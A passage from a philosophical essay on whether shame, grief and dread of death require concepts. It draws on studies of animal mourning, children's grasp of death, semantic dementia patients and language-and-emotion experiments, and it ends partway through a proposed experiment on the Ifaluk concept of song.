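Clark's account begins with rank, whereas Sznycer's, in *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions*, begins with how much people value one another, meaning how willing they are to attend to someone, associate with them and make sacrifices for them. Early humans depended on such help to survive, so damaging information about a person could do them great harm. Sznycer argues that shame evolved to stop such information from spreading and to limit the harm when it did.

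On this account, the threat of being devalued triggers shame, even if a person doesn't condemn herself. This would explain why ashamed people often hide or lie. If shame existed to make people follow rules, it would be odd for it to make them break the rule against lying. Sznycer also thinks that appeals to social norms explain little, because norms have almost nothing in common except that people enforce them. Stinginess and using the wrong fork can both be shameful, but they lower a person's value to others in different ways.

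Sznycer's and Lewis's accounts make different predictions about a case that Zahavi discusses. A man rescues a girl from drowning and gives her mouth-to-mouth resuscitation. Passers-by accuse him of taking advantage of her. He knows he has done nothing wrong, so Lewis's account predicts that he won't be ashamed. Zahavi agrees, and thinks the man would be embarrassed rather than ashamed unless the accusation made him doubt his motives. Sznycer's account predicts shame, because the passers-by now think badly of him and may tell others. If people in this position feel real shame while remaining sure of their innocence, shame doesn't require the thought that one has failed.

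Sznycer thinks guilt has a different function. Guilt responds to having put too little weight on the welfare of someone valuable, whether or not that person will ever find out. He is writing about humans, but his description doesn't mention moral wrongdoing and would also fit the bonobo that licks a companion's wounds.

His account still requires people to keep track of their own value to others. He treats self-esteem as an internal estimate of how far others accept a person. Such an estimate needn't be a thought about oneself, just as the body can regulate its temperature without a concept of a body. But people are also ashamed of secrets, and someone who dreads what the neighbours would think if they knew must have some understanding of the neighbours' minds. An account of what shame is for also leaves open what it feels like, because a mechanism that limited damage to someone's reputation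 might work just as well by making her afraid rather than ashamed.

### Demanding reflection too soon

In *Animals as Reflexive Thinkers*, the philosophers Rowlands and Monsó warn against explaining a mental state by requiring the animal to have thoughts about it, or about whether it is justified, a mistake they call "premature meta-articulation". They also warn against assuming that an animal makes a judgement because its emotion depends on that judgement being true.

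In one of Rowlands and Monsó's examples, a capuchin monkey sees another monkey get a grape for doing a task. It does the same task, gets a piece of cucumber, and after several rounds throws the cucumber at the researcher. Rowlands and Monsó argue that the monkey can be indignant without having a concept of being wronged. If it is indignant, its indignation is appropriate only if it really has been wronged, but it needn't be able to think that it has.

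They don't discuss shame here, but the argument extends to it. To feel shame, a subordinate animal wouldn't have to judge that it had fallen short. If it hadn't, its shame would be misguided because of the facts of the situation, not because of anything the animal thought. This is a good reply to anyone who rules out animal shame merely because animals can't form the judgement in Lewis's definition.

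But even if we know from this argument when an emotion would be appropriate, we still need to know which emotion the animal has. Rowlands and Monsó assume for the sake of argument that the monkey is indignant, when it may only be frustrated. Shame also has to be distinguished from fear. A small dog can fear a big dog while thinking only about the big dog. If an animal's distress were entirely about the dominant animal in front of it, it would be hard to see why we should call it shame instead of fear. So an animal may not need a standard or a judgement to feel shame, but its feeling must in some way be about itself.

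### Which part of shame needs concepts

If the scholar lost the concept of plagiarism, he could no longer be ashamed of having plagiarised, but he might still want to hide when the whole room turned to stare at him. The woman who kept quiet has nobody staring at her, and if she lost the concept of herself as a person with a character, she would have nothing left to be ashamed of. Shame at being a certain kind of person therefore depends strictly on concepts. Shrinking from other people's contempt may not, although it probably requires some sense of being its target.

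Whether the simpler reaction feels any different from fear is a more substantial question than whether to call it shame, which is partly a matter of words. Panksepp's drug studies suggest a way to find out. If a drug that reduced fear left animals just as averse to a dominant animal's disapproval, even when there was no threat of attack, submission would probably involve more than fear. Researchers could also look for toddlers who fail the mirror test but still hide from the disapproval of someone who has never punished them.

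Researchers would need to study people to learn whether the older feeling survives in human shame, because people can describe what they feel. Suppose a drug weakened submission without dulling emotions in general, and the woman took it before thinking about her silence. If she still believed that she had been a coward but no longer felt ashamed, her concepts had probably been triggering an inherited feeling in a new situation. If she felt as ashamed as ever and had lost only the urge to hide, human shame would look much more like a new kind of emotion.

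## What grief and dread of death require

In the earlier example, Ruth found Dan's chair empty one Thursday and missed him, but she expected him back. Then his daughter called, and Ruth knew he would never return. Suppose that in the spring she finds the brochure for a trip to Lisbon that she and Dan had been planning for years, and she grieves for the trip as well as for him.

Ruth only needs to be attached to Dan and notice that he isn't there to miss him. Recognising that he won't come back requires some idea of permanence, but not necessarily the concept of death, because she could also lose him for good if he broke off contact. Grieving for the trip requires the ability to think about a future that would have included him. People call all of this grief, so the claim that grief needs concepts may be true of only some of it.

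### Grief for a lost future

Ratcliffe and Richardson (2023), in *Grief over Non-Death Losses*, put the lost future at the centre of grief. They drew on a bereavement survey with 265 responses. To their surprise, 29 were mainly about not having children. One woman called it "the death of a future life". Most of what these women grieved for had never existed, but they had organised their lives, and their sense of who they were, around becoming mothers.

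Ratcliffe and Richardson distinguish grief from disappointment. An academic whose grant application fails is usually just disappointed. If repeated failures end a career she has built her life around, she may grieve for it.

On this account, grief doesn't require the concept of death, since people can grieve when nobody has died. But it seems to require a life with projects and hopes that may extend years ahead, which seems at least as demanding. Ratcliffe and Richardson say that their account applies less obviously to other animals, and that human infants may not experience loss in quite this way.

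In *Grief*, Cholbi also connects grief with identity. He thinks a death disrupts the survivor's commitments and values, and that grief is an opportunity to gain self-knowledge and form a new identity. After his brother dies, a man who spent twenty years caring for him may have to work out what he now has reason to do. If he does this by thinking about what kind of person he is, he needs a concept of himself, just as someone ashamed of her character does.

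These accounts fit much adult grief but may not describe what all grief requires. Millar (2024) points out in *Can Animals Grieve?* that when one member of a very old couple dies, the other may have little future left to lose and still grieve profoundly.

Grief also takes time. In *The nature of grief*, Ratcliffe and Fernandez Velasco (2024) cite Ludwig Wittgenstein's observation that it sounds odd to say someone felt deep grief for a second, though it isn't odd to say this of pain. A widower may accept on the first day that his wife is dead and still listen for her key in the door a month later. To believe it fully, he has to change the habits and plans that depended on her being alive. Ratcliffe and Fernandez Velasco think his many feelings along the way count as a single process of grief because they all contribute to this change.

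If they are right, grief is made up of several feelings, such as sadness, anger, fear and hope, and can include long periods when the person feels none of these. A mind without the necessary concepts might then be unable to grieve even though it could have all of those feelings.

Brain research hasn't shown that grief has a unique component. In a study published in 2003, possibly the first on grief and the brain, eight recently bereaved women looked at photographs of the person they had lost, combined with words related to their grief. The brain regions that responded also serve many other functions. Ratcliffe and Fernandez Velasco report that later studies have produced few robust findings. They doubt that better scans would solve the problem, because a scan records only a moment of an emotion that lasts for months or years.

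### What it takes to understand death

Monsó (2019), in *How to Tell If Animals Can Understand Death*, starts from seven things that developmental psychologists look for when they study what children understand about death:

- Non-functionality: the dead no longer do what living things do.
- Irreversibility: the dead cannot come back to life.
- Universality: all living things die, and only living things do.
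- Personal mortality: I will die too.
- Inevitability: nothing can put death off forever.
- Causality: death happens because the body breaks down.
- Unpredictability: nobody can know in advance exactly when a death will happen.

Monsó argues that only non-functionality and irreversibility are essential to a concept of death. If we learned that some people will live forever, the news that Smith had died would still mean what it means now. So an animal has a minimal concept of death if it expects others to do the things living animals do, and can recognise with some reliability that a particular animal no longer does them and never will again.

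An animal can react to corpses without having a concept of death. Ants remove their dead from the nest, but they also remove live, struggling ants that researchers have sprayed with oleic acid, a chemical that dead ants give off. Rats bury pieces of wood that smell of decay. An animal with a concept of death should be able to respond to a corpse in different ways, and to discover that something it took for a corpse was not one.

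In a later paper, Monsó and Antonio Osuna-Mascaró argue that this concept takes relatively little cognitive complexity, is probably fairly common in nature, and can develop independently of mourning. A lion might feel no sorrow even though it understands that a zebra won't get up again. Evidence that an animal understands death is therefore not evidence that it grieves, and an animal might also pine for a companion without understanding that the companion is dead.

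### Bereaved animals

Many of the best-known reports of animal grief come from the anthropologist Barbara King. In one that Millar quotes, a cat called Willa, whose sister had died earlier that month, wanders through the house, looks behind the pillows on a bed and wails. Willa apparently misses her sister. But her searching suggests that she still expects to find her, so it is poor evidence that she understands the loss is permanent. It doesn't show that she fails to understand this either, because bereaved people also search for people they know are dead.

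Such distress can last a long time. In a 2022 survey, owners reported negative changes, such as playing and eating less, in nearly 90% of dogs that had lost another dog from the household. In a quarter of these cases, the changes lasted more than six months. However, the owners may have been grieving themselves, which could have affected what they noticed, and the surviving dogs had also lost a playmate and part of their routine.

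Stress hormone measurements don't depend on an owner's impressions. Female baboons that had lost a close relative to a predator had higher stress hormone levels than other females that had also witnessed the attacks. This suggests that the baboons were reacting to the loss of a particular animal and not just to the danger. The finding doesn't show whether they knew the animal would never return.

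De Waal describes a baboon whose infant disappeared. A week later she returned to the place where it happened, climbed a tree, looked around and called. For weeks she did the same whenever her troop passed that spot. Like the widow on the anniversary, she was reacting to a reminder of an earlier loss, but her reminder was a place she could see. She may also have been calling because she still hoped for an answer.

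Elephants take a great interest in their dead. They touch and smell the bones and sometimes cover bodies with earth and branches. Elephants that researchers presented with bones were much more interested in elephant bones than in those of other species. But according to Monsó, they were equally interested in the bones of relatives and of unrelated elephants. So the experiment doesn't show that elephants mourn particular individuals.

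In many species of monkeys, apes and whales, mothers carry their dead infants. An orca called Tahlequah became famous for carrying her dead calf for 17 days. Monsó questions the obvious explanation that such mothers don't realise the infant is dead. Some monkeys carry a corpse in the mouth or by one hand, or leave it on the ground while they forage, which they wouldn't do with a live infant, so they evidently notice a difference. However, a dead infant can't cling to its mother's fur, so she may carry it differently for practical reasons.

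In *Post-mortem infant-directed behaviours in wild Guinea baboons*, Avilés de Diego, Dal Pesco and Fischer (2026) argue that such behaviour can be explained without a concept of death. Over about twelve years, they recorded 22 cases in which baboons carried dead infants, for up to five days. Mothers often groomed and protected the body at first. Once it had begun to decompose, some dragged it over stones, and in six cases a baboon ate part of it. None of the baboons showed visible signs of distress. The researchers suggest that an infant's features trigger care, and that a decaying body loses these features and starts to resemble food.

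Millar interprets a similar case differently. Over 25 days, a Tonkean macaque alternated between grooming her dead infant and eating it. Millar suggests that the mother was gradually coming to terms with the death, and that her old habits of care conflicted with what she was learning about the body. Both explanations predict that care will give way to neglect, with some overlap, so the sequence alone doesn't show which is right.

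A better test would separate the effects of an infant's death from those of its absence. Avilés de Diego and colleagues cite observations of Barbary macaque mothers that stayed silent while they could carry their dead infants, but called for a long time once the body was gone. This suggests that they were upset by separation rather than death. The researchers propose comparing stress hormones in mothers that keep the body with those in mothers whose infants vanish. If only the second group showed a rise, separation would be the more likely cause. Even then, a mother that kept the body might understand that her infant was dead but be calmer with it near, as some people are when they sit with a dead relative.

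*Macaque mothers' responses to the deaths of their infants* (Johnson, Talyigás and Carter, 2025), the most careful comparison so far, found little sign of grief. It compared 11 rhesus macaques that had lost an infant with 11 similar females without one. The researchers expected the bereaved mothers to rest more, eat less, groom less and show more signs of stress, as grieving people often do. The only difference they found was that the bereaved mothers rested less for about two weeks.

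Johnson and colleagues offer several explanations. Young monkeys separated from their mothers first become agitated and call (protest), and may then become withdrawn and inactive (despair). The bereaved mothers may have gone through protest without despair. They may not have grieved at all, or the study may have been too small to detect their grief. The infants had typically lived only nine days, so some mothers may not yet have formed a strong bond.

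The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Hauser proposed a more direct test, in which a dead infant's recorded distress calls are played to its mother. If she understood that it was dead, the calls ought to confuse her in a way that a living infant's would not. Monsó thinks the test would be cruel and the mother's reaction hard to interpret. A mother that rushed towards the speaker might not know that her infant was dead, or she might know and be unable to stop herself.

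### Missing one individual

The philosopher Svend Brinkmann argues that animals feel separation anxiety but not grief. One of his reasons is that grief is for an individual whom nobody else could replace. He imagines that a dog's owner disappears and an identical twin, who smells exactly the same, takes over. The dog would presumably not notice, so Brinkmann concludes that it was attached to the owner's qualities and not to the owner.

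Millar replies that a perfect duplicate of your partner would fool you too, but this wouldn't show you had never loved your partner as an individual. The thought experiment tests whether the dog can detect the switch, not whether it would mind if it could. Many animals can recognise individuals for years. Northern fur seals, for example, recognise the calls of their mothers or young after four years.

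Caring about one particular individual may also be less sophisticated than Brinkmann supposes. A baby can want its own mother even when someone else can feed and comfort it. To value people only for their qualities, the baby would have to accept anyone else who had them, and that seems to take more thought.

There is less evidence that animals can miss a shared future. Bonobos and orangutans can select a tool and keep it for up to 14 hours until they need it. Millar expects that social animals can also make plans involving one another, and that a death would disrupt them. But saving a tool overnight is very different from looking forward to growing old with someone. A bonobo might lose a companion it expected to see the next day, but nobody has shown that it could grieve for the years they would have had together.

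### Children who think death is temporary

Very young children tend to think of death as reversible, like sleep or illness. They learn the parts of the concept of death gradually, and according to Monsó they take an average of ten years to master all of it, including the idea that every living thing must die. If grief required the full concept, few young children could grieve.

A case that Millar takes from the grief researcher Phyllis Silverman suggests otherwise. At their mother's funeral, some young children kept running up to the coffin, kissing her and looking back as they ran away. Each time they seemed very disappointed. They had been told she was dead, but they were testing whether a kiss would wake her, as it woke Snow White. When an adult explained that this death was different, they became forlorn and went quiet.

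Millar thinks the children were already grieving at the coffin. In her view, grief is partly a gradual process of understanding a loss, and the understanding is mainly practical. The children were learning what their mother's death meant by finding out what no longer worked. An animal that keeps searching for a companion and slowly stops may be learning in a similar way. Millar accepts that this leaves no sharp line between grief and separation anxiety when the anxiety is about a particular individual and involves gradually adjusting to life without them.

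The children's reaction also fits a different conclusion, that understanding permanence changes grief by taking away hope, though a single anecdote can't establish much. At the coffin they were hopeful and then disappointed. When they learned that their mother would not wake up, their feelings seem to have changed, and they had nothing left to try.

Pining for someone requires no concept of death, and a mind without one can have much of what people call grief. Recognising that the loss is permanent does require a concept, but not one that only humans could have. Grief for a shared future depends on richer concepts, so in this case the claim that simpler minds cannot have some emotions is well supported. It is less clear that such grief contains a new feeling. Ruth's sorrow over Lisbon could be the same sadness she felt at the empty chair, but without hope and about something more distant.

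### Fear of dying and fear of death

An antelope can avoid death by running from a lion without being afraid of death. As Deigh argued, it may respond only to the look and smell of predators. Fear of a present threat, even a deadly one, therefore requires no concept of death.

A man waiting for a biopsy result may feel well and see nothing frightening around him, yet be afraid because he might die. His fear requires both parts of Monsó's minimal concept and the thought that death could happen to him. It does not require the thought that everyone dies, or even that he must die eventually, since he may hope for a good result and put the matter out of his mind.

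Some animals might come close to this. Millar quotes Monsó's suggestion that an animal that had seen several others die of the same cause could conclude, when it encountered that cause, that its own life was at risk. A monkey that had watched three companions die of snakebite might fear the next snake because it could kill her. It would be hard to show that she feared death and not simply the snake.

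Dreading death while healthy and safe requires more than fearing a snake or a biopsy result. A healthy woman who lies awake because she will die some day has to know that her death is inevitable and think about a time that may be fifty years away. No one has shown that any other animal can do this, and young children probably can't.

Ajit Varki has suggested that evolution selected against an understanding of death, because the resulting fear would have interfered with survival and reproduction. But an animal with only a minimal concept of death could recognise that others were dead for good without suspecting that it would die too. Varki's argument is therefore more plausible as an argument about knowing that one will die than about understanding death at all.

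Even people who know they will die may seldom fear it. Millar cites research suggesting that the brain has an early, automatic tendency to associate death with other people instead of oneself. If so, having the concept of death is not enough to make someone fear it, much as someone can understand jealousy without ever being jealous.

### Dread without an object

The philosophers Søren Kierkegaard and Martin Heidegger distinguished fear, which is of something in particular, from a kind of dread or anxiety that has no particular object. Kierkegaard connected this dread with freedom, and Heidegger connected it with a person's existence as a whole, including the fact that it will end. For example, someone sitting in her kitchen may suddenly feel that everything she normally cares about is pointless. If a friend asks what she is afraid of, she may truthfully answer "nothing".

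A feeling can be simple even if it isn't about anything in particular. A person can wake up anxious without knowing why. Rethink Priorities reports that some researchers associate anxiety with ambiguous or unknown threats, and that crayfish and honeybees show many of the behaviours that accompany anxiety in humans. If existential dread were only anxiety about nothing in particular, it might require no concepts.

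Dread seems to be existential when it concerns the person's own life, including its choices and its end. This requires a concept of oneself and of a life as a whole. But the dread is then about something, though not about any particular thing in the world. As it becomes more distinct from ordinary anxiety, it also becomes harder to separate from fear of one's own death, like that of the woman who lies awake.

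Heidegger's standard is also the wrong one for judging other minds. Monsó criticises the philosopher Bernard Rollin for following Heidegger in describing the concept of death as an understanding of "the possibility of the impossibility of one's being". She points out that adults can't fully imagine their own annihilation either. If dread of death required that, perhaps nobody would have it.

### How much dread people feel

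Terror management theory holds that people defend their culture's values partly to protect themselves from the fear of death. In a typical experiment, some participants think about their own death and others think about something else unpleasant. The theory predicts that the first group will then be harsher, for example, towards someone who criticises their country. This effect has been hard to replicate, and researchers disagree about why.

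These experiments measure how strongly people defend a worldview, so we would learn little from them about how dread feels even if the effect were reliable. How harshly a participant judges the critic may not match how afraid they feel. According to the theory, such defences keep the fear under control, so someone who defends their worldview strongly might feel very little dread.

The distinction matters for claims about intensity. Rethink Priorities quotes the neuroscientist Gregory Berns, who thinks that an animal aware of its own suffering may feel existential fear when death is imminent. If this fear is among the worst experiences, being able to feel it would extend the range of feelings that a mind could have. But Rethink Priorities adds that such fear would affect the range typical of a species only if it were common enough.

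Researchers have to ask people what they feel to find out how bad the dread of death is, and the answers need careful interpretation. Someone who says she is afraid of dying may mean that she fears pain, leaving her children, or no longer existing. Only the last is fear of death itself. A person who fears a painful death may be anticipating pain, and she could do that without believing that anything would end.

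Fear of one's own inevitable death is the clearest case of an emotion that a mind cannot have without the relevant concept. Grief has a simpler form that begins when someone is absent, and shame may have one that begins when someone glares, but nothing a person could see or hear would show her that she must die some day. If a woman who lies awake fearing her death lost the concept of her own mortality, she could no longer fear it. She might still wake at night with her heart pounding and not know why.

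## Does a new concept change the feeling or only its description?

The girl whose father broke his promise about the zoo can say that she feels betrayed once she has learned the concept of betrayal. She couldn't have said this before, whatever she was feeling, so her words don't show whether the concept has given her a new feeling or only a name for an old one.

Testing whether concepts change feelings is always difficult because people report their feelings using the concepts whose effects researchers want to measure. A new concept is therefore likely to change the reports even if it doesn't change the feelings.

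### What reports can tell us

Barrett (2004), in *Feelings or Words?*, argues that no bodily or behavioural measure corresponds reliably to anger, sadness or fear, so researchers who want to know whether people feel these emotions have to ask them. But people use the same words in different ways. Someone who says she is tired may mean she is sleepy or fed up.

Barrett tested whether people's reports reflect their feelings or only how they understand the words. In the first of three studies, 53 students recorded their feelings three times a day for 60 days. Before and after this period, they also judged how similar pairs of words were, such as "nervous" and "bored". Some people rely mainly on pleasantness in these judgments, and others rely more on arousal, meaning how stirred up or calm the words suggest someone is. Barrett checked whether people relied on the same qualities when they reported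 their own feelings.

In the second and third studies, the two tasks correlated only weakly, at 0.03 to 0.28 for the emphasis on pleasantness and 0.21 to 0.37 for the emphasis on arousal. On average, people gave more weight to arousal when they compared words and more weight to pleasantness when they reported feelings. This difference would be hard to explain if reports reflected only the meanings of words.

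Barrett thinks people are mostly reporting affect, so her studies don't help decide whether someone who says "betrayed" feels something different from someone who says "bad". She also grants that nobody can yet measure an emotional experience separately from how a person describes it, and that reports may reveal only what people believe they feel.

Asking about feelings may also alter them. Frye and Lindquist's *Language and emotion concepts in the predictive brain* describes an analysis of hundreds of brain imaging studies. When the instructions or answer options included emotion words, people's brains responded differently to the emotional images that followed, with more activity in regions that retrieve word meanings. So a questionnaire that lists "fear" and "anger" may supply the concepts whose effects the researcher wants to study.

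### An experiment on felt fear

Lindquist and Barrett (2008), in *Constructing Emotion*, looked for an effect of the concept of fear without asking anyone to name a feeling. They showed 108 students a photograph of two men talking. One man had wide eyes and splayed hands, and the other had narrowed eyes and a clenched fist. A third told a story about the frightened-looking man, which brought the concept of fear to mind, and another third told one about the angry-looking man. The rest saw a cropped, less emotional version and made up a conversation about the trees of New England.

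Half of each group then listened to emotional music while imagining something that made them feel unpleasant and agitated. The other half listened to neutral music and imagined something neutral. The students kept marking how they felt on a grid of pleasantness and arousal until they had stayed in the intended area for four or five minutes.

Finally, they went through a list of 50 risky activities, such as regularly cycling without a helmet, and marked the ones they would be likely to do. Frightened people tend to avoid risks, so Lindquist and Barrett took a low number as a sign that a student was experiencing the world as threatening. The average numbers were as follows:

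| Story | Unpleasant, agitated state | Neutral state |
|---|---|---|
| Frightened man | 20.50 | 23.61 |
| Angry man | 26.16 | 21.72 |
| Trees | 25.72 | 22.56 |

The students who had told the story about fear and then felt bad accepted the fewest risks. Neither the story nor the bad feeling alone had this effect. Lindquist and Barrett concluded that the students' bad feeling and their concept of fear had combined to produce fear.

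The evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. A planned test of the predicted pattern was statistically significant, but the overall interaction between story and mood narrowly missed significance, and each of the six groups had only about 18 students. The supposedly afraid students accepted only about two fewer activities than calm students who had talked about trees. Much of the contrast comes from the other two groups in an unpleasant state, who accepted more risks than their calm counterparts. Thinking about fear may have kept a bad mood from making students reckless as much as it made them cautious.

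A basic-emotion theorist can also say that the students were already slightly afraid. Students in the unpleasant condition later reported imagining both frightening and infuriating things far more often than those in the neutral condition. They may have felt a mixture of fear and anger, and the story may have strengthened the fear. Lindquist and Barrett found no sign that the story about fear had led students to imagine more frightening scenes, which makes it less likely that they were just reliving an old fright. But the story could have strengthened their fear in other ways. An appraisal theorist would suggest that it made them quicker to judge things dangerous.

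Avoiding self-reports was sensible, because students who had just told a story about fear might have described themselves as afraid merely because the word was on their minds. The list of activities reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since someone who is thinking about danger may decide to wear a helmet without feeling anything. But the story didn't make the calm students more cautious, as it should have if thinking about danger were the whole explanation.

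Frye and Lindquist cite a later study in which people in an unpleasant state who had access to the word "fear" saw other people's faces as more threatening. Both experiments suggest that an emotion concept can affect how a person in a bad mood sees the world. It is less clear whether the concept does so by creating a new feeling.

### Repeating a word until it loses its meaning

When someone says "anger" aloud thirty times, the word briefly loses most of its meaning, an effect psychologists call semantic satiation. *Effects of emotion words activation and satiation on facial expression perception* describes supporting evidence from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. After thirty repetitions of a word, the brain's responses to related and unrelated words differed less. Researchers can therefore use repetition to briefly weaken a healthy person's access to a concept and see what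 else changes.

*Language and the Perception of Emotion* (Lindquist, Barrett and colleagues, 2006) reports three studies. In the first, 53 students repeated an emotion word either three or thirty times, then judged whether a face matched it. They were slower after thirty repetitions. That might only mean that they had trouble with the word, so in the second study participants judged whether two faces matched each other. They were again slower after thirty repetitions, although matching the faces didn't require any words. In the third study participants had to answer quickly, and they made more mistakes after thirty repetitions than after three.

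Perhaps people silently name each face before they compare the two. Satiation would then disrupt the naming but not what they see. Gendron, Lindquist and colleagues tried to rule this out in *Emotion Words Shape Emotion Percepts* (2012), relying on the fact that people usually respond faster to a picture they have just seen. Sixty students repeated a word such as "anger" three or thirty times and then glimpsed a matching face for a twentieth of a second. They next saw a mild and an intense version of the expression and had to pick the one they had glimpsed. They were slower after thirty repetitions than after three, but no less accurate. Gendron and colleagues think the students were slower because the glimpsed face had looked different when the word had lost its meaning.

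A second study addressed two other explanations. Participants repeated either an emotion word or an unrelated word thirty times, so the number of repetitions could not explain any difference. They then judged how far apart the eyes in a face were, which doesn't require naming an emotion. Gendron and colleagues concluded from the two studies that emotion words help to form the perception itself. They also mention that children are better at matching a scowling face to the word "anger" than to another scowling face, which would be surprising if the word only named something they could already see.

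On the constructionist reading, a scowl is ambiguous until the viewer applies a concept to it. A basic-emotion theorist can accept that words help people interpret faces, for instance by directing attention to the eyebrows or mouth, and still hold that anger itself is inherited. These experiments tested only how people see emotions in others, and none measured what the participants felt.

Lindquist and colleagues, in their review of language and emotion, hold that language is part of both seeing emotions in others and having them. But a man who can't tell from his wife's face whether she is angry or afraid may have no doubt that he is angry himself. People looking at a photograph of a stranger have little to go on except the face. An angry person usually knows what has just happened, wants to do something about it and feels his heart pounding, so a word may contribute less. A constructionist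 can reply that a pounding heart is as ambiguous as a scowl. That may be true, but researchers would have to test it by studying people who are angry.

One study that Frye and Lindquist describe comes closer to answering this question. Parents reported on their children's emotions over the first five years of life. Children who used more emotion words moved between emotions in a more orderly way, for example from anger to sadness more often than from anger to pride. Children who used a word like "anger" also had more organised episodes of anger, even after the researchers allowed for age. The word may have made the feeling itself more organised. But parents who hear a child say she is angry may be more likely to describe her as angry, so the child's vocabulary could affect the reports without affecting her feelings.

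### Patients who have lost emotion concepts

Semantic dementia is a brain disease that gradually destroys people's knowledge of what words and things mean. In its early stages, it may leave their eyesight, reasoning and behaviour largely intact. In *Emotion Perception, but not Affect Perception, Is Impaired With Semantic Memory Loss*, Lindquist, Gendron and colleagues (2014) gave three such patients photographs of people scowling, pouting, smiling, wrinkling their noses, opening their eyes wide or looking neutral. They asked the patients to sort the photographs into whatever groups seemed meaningful, and compared them with 44 healthy people of about the same age.

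Nearly all the healthy people made six piles or more. EG, a 70-year-old patient, made three, which he called "happy", "nothing" and "rough". The other two patients made four piles, but they too mainly separated pleasant, neutral and unpleasant faces. The patients put between 36% and 47% of the faces into a pile that consisted mostly of a different unpleasant expression, compared with 22% for healthy people.

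The researchers then checked whether the patients could see the differences between the expressions. When the researchers started each pile with an example, EG sorted the faces perfectly, and the other two made about half as many errors of this kind as before. Those two could also sort the photographs perfectly by person. Emotion words helped them less. When the researchers labelled the piles, one patient, CP, asked, "What is anger?" They explained that people feel it when someone does something bad to them, but this didn't help.

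Constructionists argue that the patients saw only affect because they had lost the concepts needed to see an unpleasant face as angry or frightened. A basic-emotion theorist can say instead that they had forgotten what the expressions mean, much as they might forget what a corkscrew is for. Losing the concept may not be the only problem. *A tale of two hemispheres* compared ten patients whose semantic dementia mainly affected the right side of the brain with twelve whose disease mainly affected the left. The first group had more trouble recognising anger, and their difficulty remained after the researchers controlled for their overall loss of semantic knowledge.

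Losing a concept also differs from having trouble retrieving it. Frye and Lindquist describe patients with semantic aphasia, who still have concepts but struggle to retrieve them. These patients confused unpleasant faces with one another too, but emotion words helped them more than they helped healthy people. CP had lost the concept of anger, so the word "anger" could not help CP retrieve it.

*Semantic impairment disrupts perception, memory, and naming of secondary but not primary colours* (Rogers, Graham and Patterson, 2015) reports that patients with semantic dementia could distinguish very similar colours as well as other people could, but had difficulty grouping colours into categories. In Birch's terms, they had kept their acuity but lost some of their categorization power. If feelings work the same way, CP might still notice small changes in how she felt without being able to tell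 what kind of feeling it was.

The same patients had normal perception and memory of red, green and blue, but not of the colours in between, so some categories seem to survive when others don't. A basic-emotion theorist might expect fear and anger to survive too. Those two categories did not survive in the sorting task, but the task used other people's faces, and a person could lose the ability to recognise anger in others and still become angry.

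The sorting study provides little evidence about what the patients felt. The researchers selected people who, according to clinical assessments, still behaved normally and approached or avoided things as usual. If anger requires the concept of anger, someone who has to ask what anger is should no longer feel it, and one might expect her family or doctors to notice. A constructionist can reply that affect is enough to produce most of this behaviour, since a patient who feels bad and agitated can still shout or leave the room.

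Frye and Lindquist cite a study that did ask about felt emotion. Patients with damage to the temporal pole, a region involved in representing concepts, reported fewer episodes of anger, sadness, joy and other emotions in everyday life than healthy people did. Constructionists would predict this result, but a patient who no longer understands the word "angry" may report less anger even if he is angry as often as before.

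### Feelings in other languages

A whole community may lack a word for a common emotion. The anthropologist Robert Levy reported that Tahitians had no term for sadness and described their reactions to loss as fatigue or illness. A man in such a community whose partner has left him might have no energy, not want to eat, and tell a visitor that he is ill.

On a constructionist reading, he may really feel ill rather than sad. His body is in much the same state as that of an English speaker whose partner has left her, but his brain makes sense of it using a different concept. The missing word alone doesn't establish this, since Barrett herself thinks people can have emotion concepts without language. On the basic-emotion reading, he is sad and explains his lack of energy in an unusual way. Most appraisal theorists would agree that he is sad, provided he understands what he has lost.

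We can't tell from Levy's account which of these readings is right, partly because an observer who has the concept of sadness will readily see a sad man who doesn't know that he is sad. A Tahitian visitor to England might conclude just as confidently that English people mistake an illness for an emotion.

Concepts can also change feelings indirectly, which the two readings leave out. If the man thinks he is ill, he may go to bed and wait to recover. If he thought he was sad, he might visit a friend and talk about his partner. His feelings a week later could depend on which he did, even if the concept made no difference to what he felt at first. All three views can accept this kind of effect, so researchers who find that people with different concepts have different feelings would still need to ask how the difference came about.

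Comparing more languages doesn't remove the problem. According to Birch, Jackson and colleagues (2019) found enough difference among more than two thousand languages to raise a strong suspicion that people in different cultures experience even translatable emotions, such as anger and fear, differently.

Both sides can explain the differences as well as the similarities. Constructionists take the differences as signs that people have different concepts and therefore different feelings. Basic-emotion theorists can appeal to blends, as they do with *hygge*, and Birch notes that they can also appeal to cultures' different rules about showing emotions. If people in one society have to hide their fear in battle and people in another may show it, the two groups may come to talk about fear differently while feeling the same thing.

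Comparing vocabularies can show which distinctions people find worth making, but not whether two people who use equivalent words feel alike, or whether two people who use different words feel different. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding of emotion* makes the related point that support for constructionism has relied on studies of what emotion words mean. Studying another thousand languages would give a more complete account of those meanings, but their link to feelings would be just as uncertain.

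### Knowing the concept without knowing the feeling

People with alexithymia have difficulty identifying their own feelings, but they can still have emotion concepts. A man with alexithymia might be able to explain what anger is and follow a novel about a furious husband. After a colleague takes credit for his work, he slams a door. When a friend asks what is wrong, he says he doesn't know, but his chest feels tight.

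A basic-emotion theorist would say he is probably angry and unable to recognise it. An appraisal theorist would look at how he evaluates what happened. If he thinks his colleague has wronged him and wants to confront her, he has much of what anger involves, whatever he calls it.

A constructionist could say that the man has the concept of anger but his brain hasn't applied it to his own state, so he feels only bad and tense. LeDoux and Brown's theory leads to a similar conclusion. If nobody can be mistaken about which emotion they are feeling, a man who sincerely finds no particular emotion in himself doesn't have one. On both accounts, having the concept isn't enough to produce the emotion, because the mind also has to use the concept to interpret its own state.

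This distinction makes the theory hard to test. Barrett holds that the brain applies concepts automatically, usually without the person's awareness, so the man's brain could have categorized his state as anger even though he can't say so. If constructionists explain every failure to report anger as a failure to categorize, and every sign of unreported anger as unconscious categorization, none of his behaviour could count against their theory. They would need some test, other than whether he seemed angry, for whether his brain had applied the concept.

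The man with alexithymia understands the word "anger" but can't tell whether it describes him, while CP may have the feeling but no longer understands the word. If both showed the same specific signs of anger after the same insult, and not just general agitation, it would be hard to argue that concepts make the emotion. If CP reacted to an insult exactly as she reacted to a sudden noise or a sad film, that would support the constructionists.

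### Separating the feeling from the report

An experiment could better separate the two possibilities by controlling when people learn a concept. The Ifaluk concept of *song*, a moralistic admonition without an inclination towards revenge, would be a good one to teach because few English speakers know it.

Suppose participants share a sum of money with a stranger, who is really an actor, and the stranger takes far more than half. The researchers divide the participants into three groups:

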